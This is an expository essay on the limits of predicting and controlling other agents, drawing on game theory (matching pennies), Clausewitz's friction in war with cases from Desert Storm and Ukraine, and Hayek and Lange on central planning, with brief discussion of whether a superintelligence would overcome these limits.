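# Limits of Predicting and Controlling Other Agents, and Whether Intelligence Overcomes Them

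## What it means to predict and to control another agent

Predicting an agent means correctly expecting what it will do, and controlling it means getting it to do what one wants. Most plans need some of each because they depend on other people, whose minds the planner cannot fully read and whose interests the planner does not fully share. Their independent wills are a large part of what the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called friction, which makes the result of an action fall short of the plan. Economists and game theorists have worked out some of the limits on prediction and control precisely. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence have argued over whether a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, would face the same limits as a human planner or would overcome them through its greater intelligence.

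### Agents, payoffs and strategies

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of ends, such as a person, a firm, a state, or an AI system. Agents are harder to deal with than objects because they react to what they expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's path depends on its mass and the slope of the ground, neither of which depends on the kicker's plans. The person may see the kick coming and step aside or hit back, depending on how he thinks the kicker would respond. Game theory is the mathematical study of such interactions between agents.

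A payoff is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. For some purposes only the order of the numbers matters, but when outcomes depend on chance, their sizes matter too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, found a way to measure them. Their method assigns 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to the worst. If the agent is indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 0.7. The scale comes entirely from that agent's own choices, so it has no common unit with anyone else's. Payoffs are the most important kind of private information, which is whatever one agent knows and others cannot observe.

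A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation that may arise. In chess, it would specify an opening move and an answer to every possible reply until the game ends. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A rational agent may want one when an opponent can reproduce its reasoning. Suppose a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while a pursuer with a gun waits at one of them. The pursuer is as clever and well informed as he is, so she can find any reason he finds for picking a particular bridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he can surprise her only if he can surprise himself, which he can do by rolling a die.

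A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The outcome may be bad for every player, and real people may not reach it.

### One-dollar matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each hide a penny under one hand, heads or tails up, and lift their hands at the same time. If the coins match, Odd pays Even one dollar. If they differ, Even pays Odd one dollar. Assume both care only about the money and value each dollar equally.

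No pair of definite choices is stable. If both show heads, Odd would rather have shown tails; if Odd shows tails, Even would rather have shown tails too; and so on round all four combinations. An equilibrium must therefore involve chance. Let *q* be the probability that Odd shows heads. Even's expected winnings are then:

- from showing heads: *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1
- from showing tails: (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

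If *q* is above one half, heads earns Even more, so Even always shows heads. But then Odd does best by always showing tails, which would make *q* zero. If *q* is below one half, Even always shows tails and Odd does best by always showing heads, which would make *q* one. So *q* must be 1/2. Even must also play fifty-fifty, since at any other mix Odd would have a single best choice and would stop mixing. Both players then win nothing on average.

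Even could know Odd's payoffs, strategy and exact probabilities and still win only half the rounds. If Odd tosses the penny to decide, thinking harder would not help Even, because Odd does not know the next move either until the coin lands. The forum post *more on predicting agents* points out that if we measured intelligence by how hard an agent is to predict, nothing would score higher than a true random number generator, which is not intelligent at all. However, Odd's protection against prediction depends on real randomness. People who try to randomise in their heads switch sides too often, and a skilled opponent can exploit this habit.

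The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a pattern very close to fifty-fifty can also arise without a coin toss, when each player picks a side because of a small private leaning that the other cannot see. The two situations look the same to Even, but Even might discover Odd's leaning and use it to predict Odd's choice, whereas nothing in Odd's mind can reveal how a coin will land.

Suppose that a bystander adds six dollars to Even's prize whenever both coins come up heads. In equilibrium Even still shows heads half the time, because that mix leaves Odd with no preference between heads and tails, and Odd's payoffs have not changed. Odd's probability of showing heads, *q*, falls to 1/5, because Even's two options now earn the same only when 7*q* − (1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q*. Each player's equilibrium mix thus depends on the *other* player's payoffs, so somebody who does not know those payoffs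 cannot work out even the probabilities. Watching the players may not be enough to learn them either. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games with uncertain payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately.

### Four things one might predict

Whether Even can predict Odd depends on what Even is trying to predict. A forecaster may try to predict a single act, the probabilities of the possible acts, the final outcome, or the average behavior of a crowd, and success with one guarantees little about the others.

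Single acts are usually the hardest to predict. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the ways to predict a chess computer's moves. One can trace the machine's physical state or follow its program step by step, but by then the best programs were already too complex for either method. The remaining option was to treat the machine as a rational opponent, ascribing goals and information to it and working out the best move given those. Dennett acknowledged that such predictions are precarious. The forecaster may have the goals or information wrong, which is a failure of information, or may be worse than the machine at finding the best move, which is a failure of intelligence. The goals and information may also not single out one best move, in which case the forecaster cannot determine the next move by learning more about the machine's aims or by becoming more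 skilled.

Assigning probabilities to an agent's possible actions requires less knowledge than predicting which one it will take. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that assigns a probability to each legal move, and compares it with insurance. An insurer does not know which house will burn down, but it can calculate its expected bill by multiplying the probability *p* of each loss by its cost *u* and adding the results. One fire neither confirms nor refutes such a forecast, so testing it requires many cases.

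An outcome can be easy to predict even when the actions leading to it are not. A person playing chess against Stockfish 17, one of the leading engines, cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would be playing at its level. The same person can predict with near certainty that Stockfish will win, because chess engines on ordinary hardware are now "vastly stronger than all human players", according to the slides *Four Data Science Curveballs*. The example comes from *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns against building superintelligence.

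*Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how someone can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves that determine it. A weak player trying to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, can only look for the best move he himself can see, and he would name the same move for any lesser grandmaster in the same position. Yet he is right to give Kasparov the better odds. His belief that Kasparov is stronger is a belief about which final positions are likely, and it barely helps him predict any particular move. A perfect forecaster could calculate the odds of the result from correct probabilities for every move in every position, multiplied along each line of play. The weak player doesn't have those probabilities, but he can predict the result because he knows what Kasparov is aiming at and that Kasparov is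 good at getting there.

It is less clear how far this applies beyond chess. *If Anyone Builds It* extends it to AI systems acting in the real world, claiming that the smarter they are, the harder it is to predict their exact acts and the easier it is to predict that they will reach their goals. Chess suits this claim unusually well because both sides can see every piece, the rules fix what each piece may do, and skill decides nearly everything else. In matching pennies, no amount of skill gives a player an edge over an opponent who chooses by flipping a fair coin. Chess also confines the contest to the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, noted that a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Predicting the winner therefore requires understanding the game as well as the players.

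Averages are often the easiest thing to predict. If ten thousand people each toss a fair penny, no one can reliably predict any single toss, but the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Large markets can work in a similar way. A monopolist with many small customers, none of whom has any leverage, can treat demand as a given and does not need to guess what any one buyer is thinking. But this range for the pennies depends on the tosses being independent. When people copy one another, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the average can vary as much as one person's behavior.

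### Four ways to control

Force takes the other agent's choice out of the matter. A bound man goes down the hill much as the rock does.

Incentives change the payoffs of an agent's options without removing the options. For most of history armies executed deserters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why even brave soldiers might need the threat. Each soldier can reason that his presence is unlikely to decide the battle, but staying may kill him. If they all reason this way, and each realises that the others can too, the whole army may run before the enemy moves, even though every soldier would prefer that they all stand and fight. The threat of execution removes this reason to run if it makes running at least as dangerous as staying.

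Limiting what an agent can do removes some of its options and leaves it to choose among the rest. In the standard story, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships so that his men could not retreat. Persuasion changes an agent's beliefs or wishes through argument or a show of evidence, honest or not. In the same story, the Aztecs watched the ships burn, concluded that such a confident commander must have good reasons, and withdrew. The story shows one act controlling two groups by different means, though it is a game theorist's retelling and too neat to be reliable history.

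The four methods require different knowledge. Someone who sets a penalty has to know roughly what the other person fears, and someone who tries to persuade her has to know what she already believes. Someone who locks a door only has to know that no window is open.

It is also possible to have either prediction or control without the other. A woman whose brother has arrived late to every family dinner for ten years can predict that he will be late to the next one, even though nothing she has tried makes him punctual. A father who shuts the garden gate can't predict where his toddler will run next, but he has made sure that the child won't reach the road.

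### Intelligence and what goes with it

Intelligence is the ability to model a situation, reason about it and choose well. In ordinary life it tends to come with other advantages, and much of the argument over what a very intelligent agent could do depends on conflating them with it. Another example from Read the Sequences helps separate them. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets into a friend's car. She cannot predict a single turn, but she knows they will reach the airport because her friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. Only the planning is intelligence. Knowing the streets is information, and a brilliant driver without it gets lost. The car and the fuel are resources. If the roads are jammed, a mediocre driver with a police escort will beat a brilliant one without, because the police have the authority to stop cross traffic.

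Speed is a further advantage, and a toy model in *more on predicting agents* separates it from modelling capacity and data. Suppose an agent acts according to a polynomial of degree *k*, and a predictor builds models that are polynomials of degree at most *j*. If *j* is smaller than *k*, the predictor lacks modelling capacity and will usually go wrong somewhere, however long it watches. Even with enough capacity, it needs *k* + 1 distinct observations to pin down a polynomial of degree *k*, and with fewer it is guessing. A predictor with enough capacity and observations will still fail if it finishes its calculation after the agent has acted.

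The same distinctions apply to matching pennies against a fair coin. More intelligence at the table doesn't help Even, and a larger bankroll only lets Even play longer at the same even odds. A hidden mirror that shows Odd's penny gives Even information, which wins Even a dollar every round. Authority would work as well if Even could order Odd to show first, and so would speed if Even could glimpse Odd's coin as the hands lift and turn the other penny in time. A clever enough player might work out how to plant the mirror, but intelligence would then lead to winning by way of getting the information, and Odd can block that by checking the table. Anyone who claims that a smarter agent would overcome some obstacle should therefore explain how intelligence would lead to that result. For every limit on prediction and control, we should ask whether more reasoning would relax it, or more information,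 resources, authority or speed, or nothing at all.

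## Friction in war

"Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War*, an unfinished manuscript that his widow published after he died in 1831. His main example of this difficulty, which he called friction, is a journey. Towards evening, a traveller has two stages left, four or five leagues along a main road, which seems easy because he can change post-horses at each station. But at the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or very bad ones, and then he meets hills, poor roads and a dark night. He is glad to reach the next station, even though the lodging there is miserable. Nobody tried to stop him, and he could easily have coped with any one of these setbacks alone. War is full of such small setbacks, which no planner can properly describe on paper, and together they make the result fall short of what was intended.

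### An army of individuals

According to Clausewitz, an army is harder to control than it looks because it is made up of individuals, each with his own friction. Even when a battalion has a commander responsible for carrying out orders and discipline to make the men act as one, the least important of them may happen to delay it or throw it into disorder. Danger and physical exertion make this so much worse that Clausewitz ranks them among the greatest causes of friction.

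Friction in an army is everywhere, not just at a few points that can be oiled as in a machine, so chance can disrupt any part of an operation. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, so that a battalion arrives too late, and cavalry can get stuck in heavy ground when it should charge. Clausewitz compares acting in war to walking in neck-deep water, where even this most natural movement is hard to do properly. Theorists with no experience of war are like people who have never been in the water and teach only ordinary walking, which everyone already knows.

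A commander with an iron will can overcome friction, but Clausewitz warns that such a will "crushes the obstacles, but certainly the machine along with them". A general can order exhausted men to march through the night, and they may arrive on time, but he will then have to fight with an exhausted army. Clausewitz puts more trust in experience. A good general knows friction well enough to overcome it where he can, and does not expect more precision than friction allows.

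Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces Clausewitz's use of the word "friction" to a letter he wrote to his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before Napoleon's France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt. The Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. Clausewitz complained that this paralysed his teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, a gifted officer who constantly had to contend with the opinions of others. Scharnhorst was intelligent and had studied the French way of war more closely than almost anyone, but he lacked the authority to make the other generals act on what he knew.

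### Fog, friction and enemy resistance

American officers often speak of "fog and friction" together. Clausewitz used "friction" in a broad sense, for everything that separates real war from war on paper, and in a narrower sense, for one part of that. Watts lists eight sources of friction in the broad sense: danger, exertion, uncertain information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of dealing with an enemy, and a poor fit between means and ends. Most arguments about whether friction can be overcome concern uncertain information, resistance within one's own forces, and the unpredictability of dealing with an enemy.

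Fog is missing or false information. If someone had told the traveller at noon that the station had no horses, he could have stopped earlier and slept better, but there would still have been no horses. Friction in the narrow sense means difficulties like this lack of horses, which remain even when they are known about. An army that knew everything and had no one to fight would still face them. Enemy resistance differs from both fog and friction because it has a purpose, so an enemy who notices a detour will try to block it.

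Stephen Bungay, a researcher on strategy, divides the ways a commander's plan can fail into three gaps. In *The "Finely-Honed Blade"*, Samuels (2020) uses this model to compare armies. The knowledge gap is between what commanders would like to know and what they do know. The alignment gap is between what they want their units to do and what the units do. The effects gap is between what they expect an action to achieve and what it achieves, even when everyone has followed orders exactly.

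How an army commands its troops depends on how predictable its leaders think war is. Leaders who think it is largely predictable believe that headquarters knows best, so they write detailed orders and insist that subordinates follow them. Leaders who expect chaos assume that the officer on the spot knows more, so they tell him what they want to achieve and let him decide how. They can then no longer predict his actions, but they hope he will achieve the outcome they want. This works only if he wants the same outcome and is competent to achieve it.

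Information can also be of little use even when it arrives. The day before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the emir and his senior officials had secret American photographs that plainly showed Iraqi troops massing on the border. According to Watts, they remained convinced that Saddam Hussein was bluffing and that they could buy him off, as they had in earlier crises. The photographs could not show what Saddam meant to do with his army, and an attacker can always change his mind at the last moment.

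In December 1941, American commanders in the Philippines learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft reached them. They correctly reasoned that the attackers could not come from carriers, since all six of Japan's large carriers were at Pearl Harbor. But they wrongly believed that the Zero fighter lacked the range to reach them from Formosa. Their logic was sound, so thinking harder from the same premises would only have made them surer of the wrong answer. They needed to correct their figure for the Zero's range. Doubting that figure would have taken some intelligence, but finding the right one required information.

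### Planning against an enemy who reacts

Holmes argues in *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War* that Clausewitz gave planning great weight even though friction and the enemy upset every plan, and that commentators have neglected this by dwelling on the chaotic side of the book. In his reading, Clausewitz's point about interaction is that a plan must try to predict the enemy's responses and account for them, despite how enormously difficult friction makes it to carry out.

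Holmes was arguing against the historian Alan Beyerchen, who held that Clausewitz saw war as nonlinear, meaning that small causes can have very large effects. Clausewitz compared war to a wrestling match, in which many of the holds open to one man exist only because of what the other has just done. According to Samuels, most later writers have sided with Beyerchen. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a wrestler who cannot know the tenth hold in advance can still prepare for the two or three most likely responses to his first. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, but added that war had never degenerated into "blind arbitrariness". A cleverer planner should be able to anticipate more of the enemy's responses, but this helps much less with problems such as a battalion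 held up by rain.

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and influential theorist of war, thought Clausewitz had neglected the enemy's friction. In the margins of his copy of *On War* he asked, "why not magnify friction for the adversary commanders?" *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) quotes these notes and defends Clausewitz. Garard argues that friction is a condition of acting in war, the relation between one's plans and one's actions, so nobody can use it as a weapon against an enemy. She also imagines Clausewitz replying that a commander who is unsure of his own army can hardly know the enemy's well enough to disrupt it in a chosen way.

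Garard concedes that an adversary can create situations that bring more uncertainty, danger and suffering, which seems to be most of what Boyd wanted. For example, in Operation Desert Storm, the American-led campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Iraqi air force apparently planned to sit out the air war in hardened shelters. The plan failed when coalition aircraft began destroying the shelters one by one with laser-guided bombs, starting on the night of 22 January. The coalition could do this because it had found out what the Iraqis were relying on and had a weapon that could reach it. Clausewitz knew that friction acts on both sides, but Watts thinks he was more sceptical about raising the enemy's friction than about reducing one's own.

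### Desert Storm and May 1940

Military thinkers hoped to eliminate friction through reasoning even before Clausewitz's book appeared. In 1804 the Prussian officer Dietrich von Bülow claimed that an operation's success depended largely on the angle between two lines drawn from the ends of the army's base to its objective. If the angle was 90 degrees or more, he thought victory was as certain as anyone could reasonably expect. In the 1990s, some American officers expected sensors and networks to let future commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield", and a study group in Washington predicted information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy".

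Barry Watts, a retired air force officer who had helped write the official survey of the air war against Iraq, set out to test this. He began with Desert Storm because the winning coalition had satellites, stealth aircraft, precision bombs and an overwhelming advantage. He found friction at every level. On the second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. To avoid Iraqi guns and small missiles, the coalition moved most of its bombing to higher altitudes, where pilots with unguided bombs had trouble hitting bridges or dug-in tanks.

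The coalition also wanted to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme. Ten years earlier, Israeli aircraft had wrecked an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq had responded by switching from plutonium, which needs large reactors, to enriched uranium, which it could produce at dispersed, hidden sites. It also built decoys and bought parts through front companies. The coalition's bombs were accurate enough to hit the sites, but by the last days of the war its intelligence services had not identified even half of them.

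The coalition's problems in the ground war arose on its own side. General Norman Schwarzkopf wanted to destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, by having the Marines pin the Iraqis down in the east while two army corps swung around from the west. The army planned on seven to ten days. The Marines, who had learned in an earlier battle how weak the Iraqis were, planned on three days and kept to that schedule. One corps commander stopped for the first night, which Schwarzkopf had not intended. The following night the Iraqis began to withdraw, though key coalition commanders had expected them to stand and fight. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know where his leading units were. Enough of the Guard escaped to threaten Kuwait again in October 1994.

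Watts then compares this campaign with the German conquest of France and the Low Countries in May 1940. Both ended in lopsided victories, and in both the winner let a large part of the enemy's army escape. In 1940 about 338,000 Allied soldiers got away through Dunkirk. To compare the friction on the two sides, Watts suggests two rough measures:

- **Decision-cycle time** is how long a side takes to respond to events. On the morning of 13 May 1940, hours before German tanks crossed the Meuse at Sedan, French commanders still expected the main attack further north. Within days the Germans were in effect making two moves for each Allied one. In 1991 the Iraqis failed to notice two whole corps moving hundreds of miles west, and the coalition's lead was at least as large.
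- **The set of viable options** is what a side can still usefully do. It shrank quickly for both losers, but Watts thinks the gap may have been smaller at first in 1991, since Iraq could have negotiated its way out of Kuwait without giving up its independence.

From this he infers that half a century of technology had not greatly changed the size of the imbalance between winner and loser. His evidence is weak. There is no agreed measure of friction, and Watts admits that his two measures capture only parts of it and that he drew them from the same campaigns he compares. The imbalance also depends on both armies, so if Iraq had been much easier or much harder to confuse than France, the comparison could not show whether coalition friction had halved since 1940.

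Watts is more convincing on the simpler point that friction did not disappear, though his definition of friction partly guarantees this. If friction is everything that separates real war from war on paper, it will last as long as plans are imperfect, and Watts himself writes that its persistence follows "almost by inspection of its sources". A more useful question is how much friction a given improvement removes. To answer it, he turns to fights between aircraft, where he can count the results.

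### What decides an air fight

American analysts reconstructed 112 decisive air-to-air engagements fought in the Vietnam War between December 1971 and January 1973. They found that 81% of the crews who lost their aircraft, on both sides, either did not know they were under attack or noticed too late to respond. These crews lacked what pilots call situation awareness, an accurate running picture of where everyone in the fight is, what they are doing and where they will be next. The figure covers only crews who lost their aircraft. To know how much awareness protects a pilot, one would also need to know how often crews failed to notice an attack and survived.

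In trials, analysts could study winners and losers together. In the late 1970s the US Air Force and Navy flew F-15s and F-14s against smaller F-5Es over an instrumented range in Nevada. An officer who analysed the trials concluded that human interactions had influenced the results five times as much as the variables the test was designed to study, such as the number of aircraft on each side. In one practice fight of four against four, all eight aircraft were "shot down" in under two minutes. However, the rules required pilots to identify a target by eye before firing, which limited the side with the long-range missiles.

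The next trials removed much of this handicap. From 1981 the Air Force tested a new radar-guided missile, the AMRAAM, in flight simulators, with crews from ordinary operational units. The programme called for more than 1,200 engagements, and in half of the standard ones pilots could fire at targets too far away to see. The new missile helped, and the side that had it came out ahead overall, but the analysts found that situation awareness was the most important single factor in who won. Watts explains that very small differences tended to decide any one engagement, and that sorting out who should shoot at whom is extremely hard once several aircraft are manoeuvring at high speed. A pilot with combat experience who worked on several of these tests never saw a group sort this out entirely correctly in a fight of four against four or larger.

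Better information about the situation helped pilots win. In Desert Storm, American F-15Cs shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without a loss, in most cases with help from AWACS, an aircraft that watches the sky with a large radar and directs fighters. In 1993 and 1994, a squadron tested a new data link, JTIDS, on twenty F-15Cs. It showed each pilot the friendly and hostile aircraft and the targets his colleagues had chosen. In mock fights against essentially the same combination of F-15 and AWACS that had succeeded over Iraq, the pilots with JTIDS won by at least four to one.

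Of all Watts's evidence, this comes closest to isolating the effect of information, since both sides flew similar aircraft. But the display also combined the information it added into one picture, which spared the pilot work he would otherwise have done in his head while turning at several times the force of gravity. Part of the gain may therefore have come from freeing the pilot's attention, and a pilot who could think much faster might have got some of it without the display.

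The simulator trials and mock fights leave out mortal danger, which Clausewitz counted among the greatest causes of friction. Fear would presumably add to friction, so this omission doesn't undermine Watts's claim that friction persists, but it makes the exchange ratios a poor guide to what the same equipment would achieve in combat. The 28 victories did come from combat, but against an air force that hardly contested the sky. Awareness also doesn't guarantee freedom from friction, since a pilot who sees a missile one second before it hits understands his situation but can no longer do anything about it.

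Watts concludes that technology can shift the balance of friction between two sides but cannot end it for either. If both sides had the data link, the advantage would go to whichever side used it faster and better, and new, unforeseen difficulties would appear. He gives three reasons why friction will last: the physical and mental limits of human beings, the dispersal of information among many people and places (as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued about markets), and the way small differences can grow chaotically in combat. Greater intelligence would ease the human limits, and machines that never tire or panic would ease them further. The other two would hinder any planner, however intelligent, that lacked relevant facts or could not measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

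### New technology and new friction

Later work on sensors, networks and autonomous weapons mostly agrees with Watts that friction shifts from one part of war to another. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, argues that these technologies seem to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others, and may introduce new ones.

Dependence on equipment creates one new kind of friction. Carlson and Gurantz (2022), in *Clausewitz in Space*, list reliance on complex technology among the four main sources of friction in military space operations. A force that has learned to fight with a shared display may fail if the display goes dark, which gives the enemy a reason to disable it. Both sides in Ukraine have continually disrupted each other's equipment. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes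 how each side finds new ways to jam the other's drones, and the other then finds ways around the jamming. It cites an analyst's estimate that technology there has a "six week learning cycle". A method that works in spring may be useless by summer because the enemy has studied it. Better engineers can shorten a side's own cycle, but they give it a lasting lead only if the enemy's engineers do not keep up.

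Seeing more can also give people more to do. Heck (2026), in *Masters of Friction*, draws on US Army exercises to describe a "transparent" battlefield with constant surveillance and precise long-range weapons. He argues that brigades must now win the fight deep in the enemy's rear before their own troops close in, and can no longer wait for higher headquarters to do it. This transparency helps a brigade find targets but also exposes it to attack, and the brigade has to manage a larger battle with less time to decide.

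Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), treat present AI as a way to make statistical prediction easier. Prediction needs good data, and a decision also needs someone to judge which outcomes are worth pursuing and which mistakes would be worst. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable. Both are scarce in war, because enemies hide and falsify data, and allies and commanders disagree about aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated organisations, and expect opponents to attack those armies' data and judgement.

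In target selection, AI may help more with recognising targets than with predicting the effects of hitting them. A program may become very good at recognising a tank in a photograph, because a tank looks much the same from one day to the next and someone can usually check the answer. Compton (2026), in *Emerging Warfare Dynamics in the Algorithmic Age*, argues that AI and autonomous systems in the United States and China are shifting attention from tanks and aircraft to critical points in whole societies. The effects of hitting one of those points are much harder to predict. The planner has to know how a population and its government will respond to losing, say, a power station, and whether that response will help achieve the war's purpose. There are few past cases to learn from, and people may respond differently the second time.

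The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 suffered from this gap between military effects and political ends. The major fighting went very well for the United States, but more than a year later Watts wrote that it was far from clear whether Iraq would become the stable and fairly democratic state that Washington had wanted. That outcome depended on millions of Iraqis who were not under American command, and more accurate weapons could not make them cooperate.

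### Russia's plan for Ukraine in 2022

Vladimir Putin may have been misinformed by others when he planned the invasion of Ukraine, a problem that the traveller in *On War* did not have. According to *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, Putin prepared the invasion largely alone and in secret, with a small group of hard men around him, and kept out most of his policy and military advisers. To learn who in Ukraine would fight, who would collaborate and how the country would respond, he relied on networks that the Russian secret services had built there. These networks were also supposed to supply collaborators and stir up unrest.

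According to Elkus, informants told spies what the spies hoped to hear, the spies passed it to senior officers, and the officers passed it to Putin, whom no one had the power to contradict. The plan badly underestimated the resistance that the invasion met. Elkus is a commentator making an argument, and he offers no documents from inside the Kremlin. He also blames bad military planning and bad luck, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from flattering reports. But the mechanism he describes is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be stupid. An officer whose career depends on pleasing his superior has good reason to make a report more optimistic, even if he suspects that the war will go badly.

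Putin's authority seems to have made this worse. Clausewitz's Prussia in 1806 had too many commanders who could block one another, whereas in Moscow nobody could safely object. An officer who is ordered to submit a report can still hide what he believes, and the more he fears the reader, the more likely he is to do so.

Greater intelligence at the top would have helped only partly. A shrewder leader might have noticed that every report was favourable and discounted them all, as economists who model slanted reporting assume a rational reader would. He would then have realised that he did not know how hard Ukrainians would fight, which is better than being sure that they would not fight hard. To find out, he would have needed sources with nothing to gain from pleasing him, or advisers who could bring bad news without being punished. To have such advisers, he would have had to credibly give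 up some of his power over them.

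## Friction in economies and public policy

A ruler planning an economy relies on reports from subordinates as much as one planning an invasion, and fear or flattery can distort those reports. But most economic friction has other causes. Economists use the word for the costs of making an exchange: finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms, and making sure both sides keep to them. Suppose a café owner would pay up to $100 to have her oven repaired, and a repairman would do the job for anything above $80. Together they would gain $20 from the repair. If finding each other, haggling and checking the work would take $25 worth of their time, the oven stays broken, even though neither of them is foolish or hostile.

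The British economist Ronald Coase used costs of this kind to explain why firms exist. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), he noted that economists described prices as directing production, but inside a firm a worker moves between departments because his employer tells him to. Coase argued that firms exist because using the market is expensive. A buyer has to discover prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. Giving orders also has costs, because managers make more mistakes about where to put people and materials as a firm grows. A firm should therefore grow until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making that transaction in the market.

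Later economists called these expenses transaction costs. In Coase's account, each firm is a small planned economy surrounded by a market, which raises the question of how large the planned part could become.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the Austrian economist Hayek (1945) objected to central planning because nobody ever knows everybody's preferences and all the available resources and techniques. He granted that if one mind did know all this, finding the best use of those resources and techniques would be pure logic. Economists had already worked out the conditions that the answer must satisfy. For example, if another ton of tin would be worth more in food cans than in solder, some tin should move from solder to cans, until no such switch is worth making.

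Hayek accepted that a committee of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is idle or that a colleague has an unused skill. A shipper makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half-empty. Hayek thought this knowledge was as useful to society as knowing a better technique, and complained that economists looked down on people who profited from it.

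Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, since otherwise everyone could carry on with the old plan. He thought national statistics look steady from year to year because people adjust every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver, and not because random changes cancel out. Even a large mechanised factory needs roof tiles, stationery and many other things that it can't make and its managers can't foresee needing.

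Hayek thought that if a central authority asked everyone to report what they know, that knowledge would lose much of its value even if everyone reported honestly. To compile statistics, officials have to group together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. He concluded that the person on the spot has to decide.

But that person knows only a small part of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices let such a person fit his decisions to everyone else's. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users who have never heard of the mine buy less tin and more of its substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the effects spread through the economy. Perhaps a handful of people know the original cause, yet tens of thousands use tin more sparingly without anyone ordering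 them to. Hayek didn't claim that people adjust perfectly, and he allowed that prices guide them less well when prices are rigid. An economist can predict this general response without being able to say which firms will switch to what. Hayek later called such forecasts "pattern predictions", and Watts thinks theories of war can seldom offer more.

Hayek's argument about tin shows that prices save people from having to learn a great deal, but not that prices convey everything worth knowing. He wrote that it doesn't matter to tin users why tin has become scarce. That is true for a company deciding how much tin to buy this week, but a company deciding whether to build a factory for aluminium cans needs to know whether a strike has closed the mine for a month or the ore has run out. Prices also leave out harms that neither buyer nor seller pays for, such as smoke from the smelter.

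Economists who follow Hayek usually add two claims that the 1945 essay only touches on. First, people cannot put some of their knowledge into words. A baker can tell by touch that dough is ready but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Second, some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows whether a street will support a second bakery until someone opens one. Hayek made the second claim explicit in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*.

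### Lange's computer

Hayek joined a debate that began in 1920, when another Austrian, Ludwig von Mises, argued that socialism could not allocate resources efficiently. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and planners cannot tell which uses are wasteful. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would start with arbitrary prices, raise them for anything in short supply, lower them for anything in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand.

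In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that planners could now put all the simultaneous equations of supply and demand on an electronic computer and get the solution in less than a second. By comparison, the market seemed to him like an old-fashioned calculating machine.

He was roughly right about the calculation. The textbook method for solving *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns takes about ⅔*n*³ arithmetical steps, or about 670 million billion for an economy with a million goods. The fastest supercomputers now perform more than a billion billion steps a second, so they could in principle finish in under a second. A real economy is harder to solve because its equations aren't linear and producers can choose between techniques, but easier because most goods need only a few of the others as inputs. Faster machines and better algorithms keep pushing this limit back.

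The difficulty is in filling in the equations, since even a fast computer will produce a wrong plan from wrong data. For a million goods, a table showing how much of each goes into making each of the others would have a trillion entries. Most would be zero, but somebody has to find out which ones aren't and keep them up to date as machines wear out and suppliers go bankrupt. The table also needs separate columns for goods that differ in any way that matters, such as fresh milk in one town on Monday and day-old milk in another on Tuesday.

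Hayek had drawn the same distinction in arguing against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that when consumers value goods, they also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that the value of those means also depends on supply, so only a mind that already knew all the facts about both supply and consumers' valuations could deduce it.

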